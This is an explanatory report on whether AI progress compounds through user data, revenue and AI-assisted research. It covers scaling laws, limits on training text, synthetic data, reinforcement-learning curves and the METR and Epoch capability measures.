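# Does AI progress compound with deployment and data, and can a follower catch up?

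## What is the claim, and what does "exponential" mean in it?

Since at least 2017, executives, investors and policy analysts have made versions of the argument that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) compounds, mostly when discussing competition between the United States and China. In this argument, a developer with a better AI system attracts more users, who bring data and money that the developer uses to build a still better system. On this view, AI improves exponentially, and a company or country that falls behind stays behind.

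AI models are programs that developers train rather than write rule by rule. During training, computers process a very large number of examples, such as passages of text, and adjust the numbers inside the model (its parameters) so that its outputs fit the examples better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and in practice it depends on how many specialised chips a developer can run and for how long. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached at a given date. The developer or country at the frontier is the leader, and one behind it is a follower.

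Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, make the strongest version of the claim. In their account, AI capability, real-world deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another and widen the gap between leaders and followers, until falling behind becomes "essentially permanent" and neither policy changes nor market competition alone can undo it. Their model compares rival blocs on how advanced their technology is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. The blocs converge under some conditions, and the gap grows irreversibly under others. The shorter versions of the claim that have reached a wide public can easily leave out these conditions.

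### Lee, Schmidt and Amodei

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist who once headed Google's business in China, popularised the version about data. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Lee wrote that AI is an industry where "strength begets strength": more data make a better product, which collects more data, which attract talent, which improves the product again. In passages from the 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, collected in Goodreads' *AI Superpowers Quotes*, Lee argues that computing power and talent matter too, but that the volume of data will matter most. Past a certain threshold, Lee argues, talent brings diminishing returns, and an average engineer with far more data can beat the world's leading experts.

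China had the data. A review of the book in Fortune (2018) put the country's internet users at more than 800 million, and Lee cited estimates that Chinese companies outdid American ones ten to one in food deliveries and fifty to one in mobile payments. Speed of deployment came into it as well. Lee told an audience at Stanford that AI had entered its implementation phase, where the question was "who can build the fastest", according to Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?*

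Lee was arguing that the follower could catch up. The United States led in research at the time, and Lee told McKinsey in an interview that it also led in internet applications, but that Chinese companies with more data were catching up. A data loop favours whoever has the most users, who may not have the best technology today.

Lee also said that China's sophistication in business AI could pass that of the United States in as few as two years, in a 2018 talk covered in NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, judged that DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released about a month earlier, was close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei runs a competitor, and Lee was talking about business applications rather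 than general-purpose models, so this is not a clean test of Lee's forecast. But Amodei's essay also suggests why China's data advantage carried over so poorly to general-purpose models. From 2020 to 2023, developers improved their models mainly by training them on growing amounts of internet text. Developers in many countries could collect such text, whereas the delivery and payment records that Lee counted belonged to particular companies.

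Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a different argument in a 2025 TED talk, which Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development* transcribes. He imagined two rivals pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with one six months behind the other. Schmidt said even that gap was too large, because AI is a "network-effect" business in which the slope of improvement "determines everything". In his example, a company with 1,000 programmers creates a million AI programmers. Its rate of improvement rises, then rises again as it nears superintelligence, and the rival concludes, "I will not be able to catch you." Schmidt repeated the scenario at a Washington technology fair that June, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, and again in Paris in July.

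In ordinary usage, a network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as other people join, as with a telephone network. The phrase has encouraged people to read Schmidt's argument as being about user data. Sadki's *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (2025) explains the argument with a loop of more data, better models and more users, but Sadki added those steps. Schmidt's own example involves no users, and in the TED talk Schmidt said that the industry "ran out of data" and would have to generate more. Schmidt also noted in the talk that DeepSeek had published its methods and its model and that American developers adopted the improvements immediately, which is a point in the follower's favour.

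Amodei's version of the claim is the most guarded. He made it in an essay defending American export controls on AI chips, in a scenario where the controls work. If China cannot obtain the millions of chips that Amodei expected the most powerful models to need, only the United States and its allies will have such models, at least for a while. He wrote that it was unclear whether this would last, but that because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems, there was "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In this scenario, the leader gets ahead through access to chips and may then keep the lead through AI-assisted research.

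### Three mechanisms under one name

These statements mix three different ways in which a lead might feed itself.

Lee's loop, in which users supply data, is often called a data flywheel, and business consultants still recommend it. McKinsey Quarterly describes AI products in which every interaction yields labelled data for further training. It gives the example of Amazon, whose records of searches, purchases and deliveries improve its recommendations and forecasts in ways that competitors struggle to copy. The loop holds a follower back only if the data improves the model a good deal and the follower can't get equally useful data another way. Amazon plausibly meets both conditions, but predicting what a shopper will buy is a much narrower task than those people now give general-purpose models.

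In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described a loop in which spending on compute leads to stronger models, stronger models to wider adoption, adoption to revenue, and revenue to the next round of compute. "The cycle compounds," Friar wrote. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar's cycle does not include user data. Customers matter in it because they pay, and a follower with a rich parent company, patient investors or government backing can buy chips without having the customers. The parallel growth in compute and revenue also doesn't show which drives the other. Friar thinks more compute would have brought in customers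 faster, and that developers must commit to compute years in advance, so some of the spending comes before the revenue that is supposed to fund it.

AI speeds up AI research. Schmidt's claim about a million programmers and Amodei's about a durable advantage both concern this loop. A developer could run it with an unreleased model, no customers and no user data. It would need a model good enough to do useful research, and enough compute to run many copies and test their ideas.

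The speed of deployment therefore matters a great deal to the user-data loop, but it matters to the revenue loop only insofar as deployment earns money. Public deployment hardly matters to the loop through AI-assisted research. Evidence for one loop is not evidence for the others, although the loops can connect. For example, revenue might pay for the chips that run the AI researchers.

### Exponential in time and exponential in data

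A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage for every unit of time or input, so it doubles at regular intervals. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Under logarithmic growth, multiplying the input by a fixed factor only adds a fixed amount to the output. The table shows a simple example of each for the same inputs.

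| Input, such as units of data | Logarithmic: four times the input adds 1 | Power law: four times the input doubles the output | Exponential: each extra unit doubles the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 32,768 |
| 64 | 4 | 8 | about 9 billion billion |

A gentler exponential, say 1% per unit, would take longer to run away from the other two columns, but it would do so in the end. The first two rules in the table give diminishing returns, since each extra unit of input buys less than the one before. (A power law can also give rising returns, if doubling the input more than doubles the output.)

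Leading developers have described their own technology as having diminishing returns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it, and he counted data among those resources. Amodei's essay gives an example in which a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Going from 20% to 40% costs an extra $9 million, and going from 40% to 60% costs another $90 million. Neither statement is a measurement, since Altman gave no unit for intelligence and Amodei made up round numbers to explain the idea. Researchers express it more exactly in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how performance depends on a model's size, data and compute.

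Why, then, do so many people call AI progress exponential? Largely because the inputs have grown that way over time. OpenAI's threefold growth in compute each year is exponential growth in the strict sense. Suppose a score S depends on resources R through S = a + b·log₁₀(R), where a and b are constants, and suppose the resources start at R₀ and multiply by g each year. After t years

S = a + b·log₁₀(R₀) + (b·log₁₀ g)·t

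and the score rises by the same number of points every year. With Amodei's 20 points per tenfold increase and resources that triple annually, the gain is about 9.5 points a year. Exponential spending has bought a straight line.

If capability instead follows the power law in the table, output grows with the square root of input. Tripling the input every year then raises output by about 73% a year, which is exponential growth over time, even though each doubling of output still takes four times the input. An upward-bending curve of capability over time is therefore compatible with diminishing returns to data, and is not enough by itself to show that data become more valuable as they accumulate.

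Altman offered a reason why a compounding loop might survive diminishing returns. Altman wrote that the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", so there was no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon. If customers will pay ten times as much for a model that scores modestly higher, revenue can keep funding better models even when each point costs more than the last. The argument depends on what buyers will pay, and Altman, who sells to them, gave no figures for that.

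Lee emphasized data but rejected the idea that AI itself improves exponentially. In *We Are Here To Create* (2018), Lee said that applications of existing AI were spreading exponentially and that this would end once developers had built them all. Lee described "exponential inventions" as "a ridiculous concept".

### Capability gap, calendar lag and catch-up time

"Behind" also has several meanings. Suppose a leader scores 60 on a benchmark and gains 10 points a year, while a follower scores 50. The capability gap, the difference in score at one date, is 10 points. The calendar lag, the time since the leader had the follower's current score, is one year.

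Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to match the leader's score, and calculating it requires an assumption about how fast the leader improves in the meantime. If the leader stays at 60, a follower that starts at 50 and gains 10 points a year catches up in one year. If the leader also gains 10 points a year, that follower never catches up, although it reaches 60, the leader's score today, in one year. Against that leader, a follower gaining 12 points a year would catch up in five years.

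A gap can also widen while the lag stays the same. On a different scale, with no upper limit, the leader's capability might double every year while the follower traces the same curve a year later. If the leader has 100 now and the follower 50, next year they will have 200 and 100. The gap will have doubled, but the lag will still be one year. Likewise, a steeper slope does not by itself lengthen the six-month lag in Schmidt's scenario, because a rival on the same curve still reaches every point six months late. The lag grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress, perhaps because it lacks the chips or the data. If the lag doesn't grow, the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses a brief but very large gap to stop the rival. Schmidt's imagined rival fears this, saying the leader would have the tools to "destroy me".

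### What the claim predicts

If AI improves exponentially with data, each equal batch of training data should improve a model more than the one before. A weaker version of the data loop doesn't require rising returns. A leader with more data could stay ahead even under diminishing returns, but the advantage from each extra user would then keep shrinking.

The developers with the most users should also come to have the best models, and those with few users should struggle to reach the frontier at all. Lee's forecast for China was of this kind. The revenue loop implies a looser version, in which capability follows money and compute, and users matter for the revenue they bring in. AI-assisted research implies no particular link between capability and user numbers.

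Each of the three mechanisms, if it is strong enough to shut a follower out, should make the calendar lag grow, so that a follower six months behind is later nine months behind, then a year. A widening gap in scores isn't enough to show this, because a constant lag also produces one when the curve is steepening. If the lag held steady or shrank over several years, that would be strong evidence against the loops through user data and revenue, which have had years to work. It would be weaker evidence against Schmidt's argument, because he puts the steepest part of the curve close to superintelligence, and his main prediction is therefore about a period that may not have begun.

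## How much does a model improve when it gets more data and compute?

Researchers can check directly whether extra data brings rising or diminishing returns in language models. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss. They test the model on text it has not seen, record the probability it gave to each correct token, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%, and at 1.9, about 15%.

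### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other five symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast the terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team built with it.

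The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With 1 trillion tokens, the data term is 410.7 divided by (10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.18. With 10 trillion tokens, it is about 0.09. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.085, the next by 0.045 and the one after that by 0.023. Each increase takes ten times as many new tokens as the last, so a token added between 10 trillion and 100 trillion lowers the loss, on average, by about one-nineteenth as much as a token added between 1 trillion and 10 trillion.

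Later work has changed the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart by reading the colour of each point. They fitted the formula again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published formula even less accurate. The old values implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, the ratio the original team had used to train Chinchilla. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, had already fitted the formula to a different body of web text and found both exponents to be about 0.353.

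The table shows the data term, B/Dᵇ, under each fit.

| Training tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Muennighoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.179 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| 10 trillion | 0.094 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| 100 trillion | 0.049 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The two later fits agree closely, and both predict even smaller gains from additional data. But the original experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens, so all of the numbers in the table are extrapolations, and their third decimal place is much less certain than the direction of the curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the constants in such fits nearly always depend on the range of runs included. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and found that it predicted larger runs less accurately as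 the gap between them widened.

Even a difference of 0.02 or 0.05 in loss matters. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with Gopher, an older model with 280 billion. Both used the same training compute, but Chinchilla saw about four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The original formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.05 below Gopher's, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues puts it about 0.02 below. Under either fit, going from 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens at a fixed model size would lower the loss by roughly the same amount again. That might not raise the MMLU score by another 7.6 points, but a leader with ten times the text would have a real advantage, though it would have had to pay for 90 trillion more tokens.

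### Compute, and why progress looks steady

Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A developer with fixed compute therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so with 100 times the compute, a developer should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces this advice to the scaling law's exponents for parameters and tokens being nearly equal, and the advice has held up better than the individual constants.

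With the best split, the excess loss, L − E, falls in proportion to C raised to the power −ab/(a + b). That exponent is about −0.15 with the original values and −0.18 with the refit. Ten times the compute therefore removes 30% to 34% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes about 50 to 90 times the compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would have an excess loss 1.4 to 1.5 times the leader's.

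The compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year, according to an estimate cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the formula implies that excess loss falls by about 20% a year, halving about every three years, even without better methods. In absolute terms, each year's improvement is smaller than the last.

Engineers met the same mathematics in manufacturing long before anyone trained a language model. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubled. This relation is the experience curve, and it is a power law:

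cost = c·X^(−w)

where X is everything the industry has produced so far, c is a constant, and w sets how quickly costs fall. If w is 0.32, each doubling of X cuts the cost by about 20%. Now suppose that cumulative output grows exponentially, so that X = X₀·e^(gt), where t is time in years and g is the growth rate. Substituting this into the first equation gives

cost = c·X₀^(−w)·e^(−wgt)

Cost now falls exponentially over time, at the rate wg, even though the manufacturer still learns less from each additional unit than from the one before. With w = 0.32 and output growing by about 35% a year (g = 0.3), costs fall by about 9% a year.

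Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using the cost and production records of 62 technologies. They fitted six proposed laws to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each law forecast the later part. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, came very close. This is because production had tended to grow exponentially, and in that case the two laws give almost the same forecast.

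A smooth exponential trend over time therefore can't show whether experience is driving it. The two laws make different predictions only when growth in the input slows, because under Wright's law progress then slows too. For language models, text is the input whose growth is most likely to slow first.

### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted this figure for the quality of the text and the benefit of using it more than once. They expected developers to start using all of it between 2026 and 2032. Educating Silicon's *how much llm training data is there in the limit* (2024) put high-quality web text at 60 to 160 trillion tokens and every book ever published at about 21 trillion.

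These remain the standard estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the range of 2026 to 2032 and puts the training sets of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the figures for several of their largest models. The stock of web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to estimates that Kim and colleagues cite, and AI generates a growing share of the new material. The AI Index reports an analysis in which AI generated more than half of newly published online content from January 2025.

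If a developer that now trains on 30 trillion tokens used the full stock of public text, 300 trillion tokens, at the same model size, its loss would fall by about 0.033 with the original Chinchilla values and 0.014 with the refit. Public text is available to both followers and leaders. If the text ran out, developers could keep enlarging their models, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the gains would level off after the equivalent of about 100 times more compute.

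willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* argues that leading models have felt alike because their developers trained them on much the same internet, and that they will diverge as developers collect exclusive data. This is plausible, but the scaling law can't settle it because the law counts every token as equally useful. Exclusive data could give one developer a lead in a particular subject even if the total number of tokens hardly mattered. Such data could come from users, but a developer can also commission or buy it.

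### Repeating text and rewriting it

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for about four epochs worked almost as well as training on the same amount of fresh text. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they saw meaningful gains up to about 16 epochs and none beyond 40.

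More recent measurements show that the limit on repeating data depends on the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each run with models trained only on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens dropped to half after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300.

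Repeating the same data eventually harms a model, because it starts to memorise its training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. For a pool of 500 million distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted law predicts the lowest loss from a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Using more compute for a larger model or more epochs makes the predicted loss worse.

A data shortage also hurts large models more than small ones, which the Chinchilla formula can't represent. Its data term doesn't depend on model size, so halving the data raises every model's loss by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens and found that having less text hurt larger models more. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*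 (2026) likewise found a steeper penalty for repetition in larger models. This supports the data argument, because when text is scarce, a leader with a large model and exclusive data may gain more from that data than the table above implies.

Better training methods can partly make up for a shortage of data. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, whereas Kim and colleagues looked for the best recipe for 200 million tokens of text and unlimited compute. They increased weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual setting. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the combination needs 5.17 times less data than the standard approach to reach the same loss. Xu and colleagues added a training step that hides random tokens in the input, and estimated that it helps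 as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

All of these experiments are very small. A dataset of 30 trillion tokens is more than 100,000 times larger than one of 200 million. Kim and colleagues predict that their gains will persist with more data, but nobody has published a test at the scale of the leading models. The methods save data by using more compute, so they would help a follower with plenty of chips but little text much more than one that is short of chips.

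Developers can also have a model write new training text, called synthetic data. A common method is to have a model rewrite a web page as, say, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. These rewrites can improve training even when the model that writes them has learned only from the original text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, had it rewrite the same text, and trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, training on the mixture gave better results than the best they got from repeating the originals alone.

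In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues had plenty of natural text and used an existing model, SmolLM2, to do the rewriting. The best share of rewritten text rose with the compute budget, from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest. The largest resulting model used about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute and predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 collections, though SmolLM2 was slightly better on average. Rewrites helped most with mathematics and code, where SmolLM2 had trained on specialised material that the web text lacked, so part of that gain came indirectly from SmolLM2's training data.

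The usefulness of synthetic data depends on its source. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as patterns of nested brackets, which developers can produce in unlimited quantities. With the same compute, repeating 100 million tokens of natural language worked better than any of these sequences. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pre-training, and judged it more useful in the later stages of training. The experiments by Roberts and colleagues, published later, weaken that judgement somewhat, but they used models far smaller than the leading ones.

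Developers can also get more out of the text they have by removing duplicates and choosing better documents. The AI Index credits such work for the performance of OLMo 3.1 Think, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, from the American developer xAI. It calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks. That is generous, since its own chart for one mathematics competition shows an OLMo 3 model at 78.1% and Grok 4 at 92.7%. The lower score is still remarkable for a model of that size, and a follower can clean its data without any users.

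### Training on tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning relies much less on human text. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program grades each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best when a program can check the result, as with a math problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. The model generates most of its own training material, and the developer supplies the tasks and the compute.

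Does performance then grow without limit? Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on this question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practised on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems aside and measured how often the model solved them. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

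P = P₀ + (Pₘₐₓ − P₀) / (1 + (Cₘᵢ𝒹/C)ˢ)

P₀ is the pass rate at the start, Pₘₐₓ is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, Cₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. If s is 1, three times Cₘᵢ𝒹 gives 75% of the possible gain and nine times gives 90%. After that, even a very large increase in compute can add only the remaining 10%.

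Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling, however, depends on the method and model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned mathematics more efficiently, but the benefit of size levelled off among the largest models tested.

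Developers can thus keep making progress by moving from one S-curve to the next, using new methods, larger models and harder tasks. A follower can do the same if it can learn or rediscover the methods and afford the compute. But it may lack good tasks with reliable checks. Someone has to build these, and they are much scarcer for work such as running a business than for mathematics or code.

### Does any measure of capability rise exponentially with data?

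No common measure of performance improves exponentially as a model gets more data and compute. Loss falls as a power law towards a floor, and the pass rate in reinforcement learning levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Most benchmark scores are capped at 100%, so they couldn't rise exponentially for long, however quickly the model improved.

A defender of the claim could reply, with some justification, that these are the wrong measures, because a small drop in error can make a large difference to what a model can do. Suppose a task has many steps, one mistake ruins it, and the model makes a mistake on 1% of steps. The model will finish a 69-step task about half the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the task length it can manage at that success rate to 138 steps, and there is no upper limit on this length.

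But if the error rate falls with data as the data term of the scaling law does, the length of task a model can manage grows in proportion to Dᵇ. With b at 0.37, ten times the data makes those tasks about 2.3 times longer, so returns still diminish. Errors on a particular kind of task might fall faster than the average loss, and if the exponent for those errors went above 1, returns would increase for as long as that lasted. Even then, task length would grow far more slowly than exponentially with data.

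No common measure of language models has improved exponentially with data. Such growth would be hard to miss. Suppose that a model's capability doubled with every fixed batch of text, and that the amount of text added tripled each year. If capability doubled once in the first year, it would double three times in the second, nine times in the third and 27 times in the fourth.

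## Has AI progress been exponential over time, and what has driven it?

The length of software task that an AI model can complete, a widely cited measure of AI progress, has grown exponentially since 2019. On another measure, which combines the results of many benchmarks, the best models' scores have risen roughly linearly since the second half of 2024. The two measures cover many of the same models, and most of the difference between the trends comes from the scales used.

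### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes an average of the successful times. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, P, from the human time, t:

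P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

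METR's original dataset, from March 2025, showed the frontier horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). An exponential fitted those data much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbola, which rises faster than any exponential and reaches infinity on a definite date. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a faster recent pace, with METR's doubling time for the period after 2023 at about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158).

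By early 2026 the models were becoming too capable for METR's test to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough to show where the model began to fail. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published results from a suite with much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

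The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. In the January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

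All of this applies to well-specified tasks that a program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It also found that models did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. The November suite added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

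Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the internal ones. If the ratio stayed fixed at 33, internal progress would only lag by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. These data cover only four months, but if the trend continues, the exponential in METR's record will be a poor guide to progress in everyday research.

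### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the formula behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. With α equal to 1, a model whose capability matches the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit weaker scores 27%, and a model two units stronger scores 88%. Epoch fits all the values of C, D and α together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In August 2026 the index covered about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and the typical model had results on only a minority of the benchmarks.

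*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, above GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch also changed its statistical method that month. The new method gives better-justified error ranges, but it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

Scores on Epoch's index have no natural zero or unit. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150 because it redefined the scale. Percentage comparisons are therefore meaningless. Fable 5.2 can't be called 3% more capable than Astra, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, and the index can't be said to grow by some percentage each year. It can only show whether models are gaining points faster or slower than before.

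### Why one record curves and the other is straight

The two formulas are almost the same. METR's can be rewritten as P = σ(k(log h − log t)), where log h, the logarithm of the horizon, replaces Epoch's capability C, and log t, the logarithm of the human time, replaces Epoch's difficulty. If C rises by a constant number of points a year and log h rises in proportion to C, then log h also rises linearly and h grows exponentially.

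Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra gives a rough conversion rate between ECI points and time horizon. Astra scores 19 points higher on the ECI, and its horizon of about 40 hours is about 17 times as long as GPT-5's, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of the horizon therefore corresponds to between four and five ECI points. Lewis found a similar relationship within METR's own data, where completing another 6% of the tasks goes with about one doubling of the horizon.

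Lewis thinks there is no good reason to believe that either scale measures capability itself. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would exceed all previous progress since the beginning of computing. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the exponential may arise because people take exponentially longer as a problem gets harder for them. A mathematics student might need weeks to solve a problem that takes a specialist an afternoon, without being a hundred times worse at mathematics.

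That objection is a good reason not to treat task length as intelligence, but it is weaker if the question is about usefulness, because employers pay for labour by the hour. Price is another measure with a true zero, and it has also fallen exponentially. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that since 2023 the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. So AI progress has been exponential in task length and in cost, but "exponential" has no clear meaning on a scale of general capability.

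### Did progress speed up in 2026?

Both records got steeper in 2024. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope of the frontier ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and was roughly constant before and after. The change coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

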